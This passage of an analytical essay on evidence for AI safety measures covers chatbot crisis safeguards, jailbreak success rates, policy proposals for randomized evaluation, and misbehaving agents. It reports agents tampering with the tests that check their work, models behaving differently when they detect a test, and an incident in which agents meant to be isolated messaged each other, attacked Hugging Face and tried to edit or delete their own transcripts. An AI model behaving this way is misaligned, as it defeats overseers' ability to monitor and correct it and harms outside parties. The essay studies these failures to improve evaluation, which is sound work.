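Pooling cases from many places could make a trial of a widely used tool large enough. By 2020, according to Greiner and colleagues, dozens of places had adopted the PSA, including three whole states. The trial with 73,000 cases per group would take 32 counties like Dane about two years. If the true effect were only 0.28 points, the same counties would need more than ten years, which is probably impractical. But a smaller trial could still rule out a benefit large enough to justify the tool's cost.

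Courts could also reduce the number of hearings a trial needs by asking judges for a provisional decision and randomizing only when the tool disagrees. In Dane County, about 30 percent of the commissioner's unaided decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation. If the disagreements were otherwise typical cases, the trial would need about 43,000 hearings in total instead of 145,000. But judges may be reluctant to change a decision they have just made, as the child protection teams in Douglas County seem to have been.

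Randomizing is also easier for software than for many other public programmes. According to the UK guidance, an agency can often control exactly who gets a digital tool and when, which it can't easily do with something like a new road.

Technical difficulty is a good explanation for why many existing trials are inconclusive and why a single county or police force rarely has convincing evidence of its own, but a weaker one for why there are so few trials. If agencies were trying to run trials and failing, we would expect many more inconclusive trials and many small studies of whether a score changes decisions. We would also expect the most trials where they are easiest to run. Yet many hospitals replaced Epic's first sepsis model without randomizing the switch, even though they already record deaths.

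I think the difficulty of running a good trial explains much of the shortage of trials among small agencies, but only a minor part of it among widely used tools, where incentives and trust in validation probably matter more. The difficulty also weakens the incentives, since an official with little to gain from a trial has even less reason to pay for one that will probably be inconclusive.

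## What this means for evidence that AI safety measures work

AI companies rarely have the sample-size problem that keeps most counties from testing whether their tools improve outcomes. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and OpenAI could apply a new safeguard to a million of them chosen at random. Even so, no company appears to have published a randomized or staggered comparison showing that one of its safeguards reduced harm to people.

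The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, says some safeguards have a much better real-world record than others. An update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, attributes uncertainty about how well safeguards work partly to a lack of shared ways to measure their performance in use. Most published evidence consists of benchmark scores, tests that imitate real use, and data companies collect by monitoring their own services.

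### Safeguards for people who use chatbots

The best monitoring data come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). With help from clinicians, OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad responses to people in distress, trained GPT-5 to follow them, and estimated how much less often the model's responses fell short.

| Type of conversation | Automated benchmark, against the previous GPT-5 | Real conversations, against the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against the older GPT-4o |
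| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 89% fewer failures | 65% fewer | 39% fewer |
| Suicide or self-harm | 61% fewer | 65% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 94% fewer | 80% fewer | 42% fewer |

The benchmark column shows failure rates calculated from OpenAI's published scores. For suicide and self-harm, the share of good responses rose from 77 to 91 percent, so the failure rate fell from 23 to 9 percent.

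The figures from real conversations are the most useful, and they suggest that the benchmark exaggerated two of the three gains. But they are before-and-after estimates, and they depend on OpenAI's ability to find very rare conversations among an enormous number of ordinary ones. Judging the responses is also hard, and clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

These are all process measures, like the time a sepsis patient waits for antibiotics. A reply that recommends a crisis line probably helps some people, but OpenAI's figures don't show how many people called or whether fewer hurt themselves.

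OpenAI's later evidence is weaker. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, along with training to notice risk that builds up gradually. Safe responses improved by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but this was in a simulated deployment, using conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the improvement could be from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90.

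For parental controls, OpenAI reports "encouraging engagement from families", which measures uptake. An outside group, the Youth AI Safety Institute, has tested whether the controls work as advertised. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers ChatGPT for Teens, the protections for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI launched in August 2026. Testers posing as teenagers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. Accounts registered as adults never switched to the teen version, even when the testers using them said they were 13.

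The alerts to parents did badly too. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and none triggered an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings.

The institute calls the launch a "natural experiment", but a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of any other change OpenAI made to ChatGPT in those weeks. Test accounts may also differ from real ones. If alerts depend on an account's history, they could work better for a teenager who has used ChatGPT for a year than for a tester with a new account. A teenager who signs up during a crisis would not get that benefit. Counting alerts also doesn't measure whether parents respond in a way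 that helps.

Studies of what happens to users are feasible. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a wellbeing app at several institutions. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among people with the app. Without a control group, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of the app. The app had no detectable effect on negative emotions. However, the trial tested a product rather than a safeguard.

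OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have run controlled experiments on how using ChatGPT affects people. The heaviest users had worse outcomes, but this was only a correlation. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the safety researchers thought of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. ChatGPT now has such reminders, but OpenAI's 2025 announcement mentions them without giving any measure of their effect. OpenAI could easily test them by showing them to a random half of the people in long sessions and surveying both halves a month later.

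### Safeguards against misuse

Developers train AI models to refuse to help people make weapons or commit crimes, and they filter both requests and answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that these defences have improved but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

The security company Gray Swan tests AI models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Its benchmark, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, updated in December 2026, reports the chance that an attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it is 2.9 percent against Astra and 6.2 percent against Neon.

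These rates sound low, but an attacker can try again:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^attempts**

An attacker with a 1.4 percent chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may suspend the account long before the fiftieth. Still, figures from Gray Swan's public competitions, covering 26 models, show how much persistence matters. Only 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26 percent, broke a model at least once.

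A successful jailbreak may cause no harm, since the answer may be useless or the person may never act on it. Monitoring data can't easily show whether a safety measure reduces harm, because a company can count only the misuse it detects. If detected misuse falls after the company adds a new filter, there may be less misuse, or the people responsible may have become better at hiding it.

### Measures against bad conduct by AI agents

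AI agents carrying out long tasks on their own sometimes cheat, for example by tampering with the test meant to check their work. Gray Swan measures how often this happens across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

These benchmark scores can help someone choose an agent, but they don't show which safety measure works, because the models differ in many other ways. To find out whether a measure works, a developer has to compare the same model with and without it.

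Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, test a measure more directly. Developers often use an automated monitor to penalize cheating during training, but this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The measured rate of cheating then falls further than the actual rate. Hu and colleagues instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then delete that set. This prevented cheating, including some that the monitors couldn't detect. The results are promising, but they come from laboratory tests with small models and simple monitors.

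Tests of larger models can also mislead because models can behave differently in tests and in deployment, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. A model that detects signs of a test may get a better safety score than its behaviour in deployment would justify. Cheating can distort results too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

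The most informative evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a failure at OpenAI in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

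One incident shows that isolation can fail on a large scale, but not how often it fails. The agents also looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. Monitoring relies on those transcripts, so an agent that can alter them can make a safety measure look better than it is.

### The argument for continuing evaluation

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that US law already gives federal agencies the authority to demand better evidence. Benchmarks, organized attacks, impact assessments and audits can all reveal problems, but they lack a control group and so can't show what a system caused. Ho and colleagues want agencies to add methods they already use for other programmes. Under a 1993 law, agencies would report on performance targets for every AI project. Procurement rules would support continuing quality checks, with much of the burden on the vendor.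 Agencies would test high-stakes systems in pilots or randomized trials under the Evidence Act, a 2018 law that requires them to plan studies of their most important questions.

One example is a randomized trial in Colorado of a generative AI tool that helps staff establish the facts of benefits claims. Staff liked the tool, and results were better than in the past, but it didn't save time compared with the control group. An agency that relied on staff surveys and old records could easily have bought the tool to save time. The tool may have made decisions more consistent, as Philadelphia's bail grid did.

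The Colorado result also shows a weakness in the scheme that puts pilots in the same category as randomized trials. A pilot without a comparison group would have made the tool appear to save time.

Agencies have made little use of these powers. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications that affect people's rights, but its 2025 evaluation plan doesn't mention AI. The Treasury has over 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. The customs agency's system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo beat all its performance targets, but none of them measured accuracy or false alarms. Ho and colleagues take seriously the concern that evaluation will become mere paperwork, but argue that whether it does depends on specific measures, independent access and real consequences for vendors.

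That is reasonable for software that agencies buy, but these laws don't cover a teenager using a chatbot at home. For private products, Ho and colleagues rely on buyers to insist on testing and vendors to compete on evidence. Sellers of medical AI have been able to compete on evidence for years and have rarely done so.

The best argument for measuring effects may be that experienced people can badly misjudge them. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, randomizing whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI.

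Estimates from a follow-up that METR described in early 2026 suggested a speed-up. But some developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR considered the new data unreliable. The original slowdown is a poor guide to today's much better tools. It still matters that developers misjudged how AI affected their work, because people who judge a safeguard by how well it seems to work could make the same mistake.

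### Where the comparison with risk tools breaks down

Suppose a harm affects 1 in 1,000 users and a safeguard cuts it by 10 percent. The formula for the number of court cases gives about 1.5 million users in each group (a simpler version gives 1.6 million). Both groups together would be about a third of 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. Rarer harms take far more people:

| Users harmed without the safeguard | Users per group to detect a 10% cut | Users per group to detect a 50% cut |
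| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 million | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 150 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.5 billion | 47 million |

A company can run a smaller trial by studying only people at high risk. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 900 million weekly users, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. If 2 percent of them (an invented figure) needed hospital treatment for self-harm within three months, a trial could detect a 10 percent fall in that rate with about 73,000 people in each group. The company could compare two kinds of response when it doesn't know which is better, but it should not withhold all help from people in crisis to create a control group.

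Measuring the outcome would be much harder than finding enough people. Chat logs don't show who went to hospital. Someone who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. The Colorado child protection researchers linked their cases to statewide hospital records, but a chatbot company would probably need its users' consent to do the same. If it used a survey instead, the people in most trouble might not answer.

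The company also controls the logs and decides what to publish, whereas a county that wants to test a bail tool can at least look up its own court records. The company may have little to gain from learning that a safeguard it advertises does nothing, as Pritchett's model predicts for any programme that already has support.

Misuse is harder to study in a trial because attackers adapt. If a company gave a stricter filter to a random half of its accounts, a blocked attacker could open another account, with an even chance of avoiding the filter, or move to a competitor's model. The trial would then show less misuse with the filter even if the attacker got the same answer elsewhere. Giving everyone the filter would stop attackers from avoiding it by switching accounts, but would also give them more reason to find a way through it. A trial might therefore overestimate or underestimate the filter's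 lasting effect.

The comparison works best for AI agents, because a company can give the same agent the same tasks with and without a safety measure. Detecting a fall in cheating from 2 percent to 1 percent would take about 2,300 runs in each group, which is manageable. Someone would have to check for cheating independently of the monitor being tested, or any cheating the monitor missed would not be counted.

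No trial can show whether a safeguard prevents an engineered pandemic. Such a disaster may happen once or never, so there are no rates to compare between groups.

### What a funder or regulator could ask for

A funder could attach six conditions to a grant for work on a safety measure, and a regulator could apply the same conditions to companies that advertise a measure as effective.

Developers should name the outcome they expect to change, such as hospital treatment for self-harm or unauthorized actions by agents. They may then improve that number at the expense of other outcomes. For example, a chatbot that refused to discuss sadness would have almost no failures in crisis conversations. Naming a second outcome for the most likely side effect, such as people in distress giving up on seeking help, would make such a tradeoff harder to hide.

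Tests of AI safety measures should also have a comparison group. As with bail tools, the objection that this denies some people a protection is strong only when there is already good evidence that the protection works. Companies also already make some users wait for protections. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, OpenAI introduced the features of ChatGPT for Teens gradually. Choosing at random who got them first would have created a comparison group at almost no extra cost.

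A plan registered in advance would stop a company from choosing the most flattering result afterwards. The company can register the question, the outcome and the method of analysis and still change the software during the trial. A more detailed plan could be out of date before the trial ends, because AI products change so quickly. The company can amend the plan publicly if it has to.

An independent evaluator needs access to the data, which raises serious privacy and security concerns. Conversations about suicide are among the most private records a company holds, and details of a safeguard can help people defeat it. Evaluators can reduce both risks by working on the company's premises, as two METR staff members and a contractor did at OpenAI for a total of six days while investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.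 OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and its planned fixes were outside the scope. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. That is encouraging, but a regulator should let evaluators set the scope and have access without needing the company's invitation.

Contracts can also block access. Ho and colleagues describe an AI start-up whose licence would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of its product, but the school negotiated the clause away. They suggest that Congress make such clauses unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

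Companies have more reason to resist the requirement to publish every result than any other condition. If a company must publish a bad result, its safest choice is not to run the trial. A regulator can weaken that incentive by barring companies from advertising that a safeguard reduces harm unless they have published a comparison. Evaluators could publish the size of the effect immediately and hold back details that would help attackers.

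For rare disasters, developers should test each step that leads to harm. For a biological weapon, the questions include whether an attacker can get past the safeguards, whether the model's answer helps, and whether anyone notices in time. Gray Swan's scores address the first question. For the second, Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 RAND study in which people planning a simulated biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. That result is out of date because today's models are far more capable, but researchers can repeat the comparison with each new generation.

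The strongest objection is that testing defences separately can give false confidence. Suppose a filter stops 97 percent of attackers and account monitoring catches 90 percent of typical offenders. If the two defences fail independently, 0.3 percent of attackers get past both. But attackers skilled enough to beat the filter are probably better than average at avoiding detection. If monitoring catches only half of them, 1.5 percent get past both, five times as many. Developers should therefore have the same attackers try to get past all the defences in sequence, and use the results to find the weakest defence, not to calculate the probability of a catastrophe.
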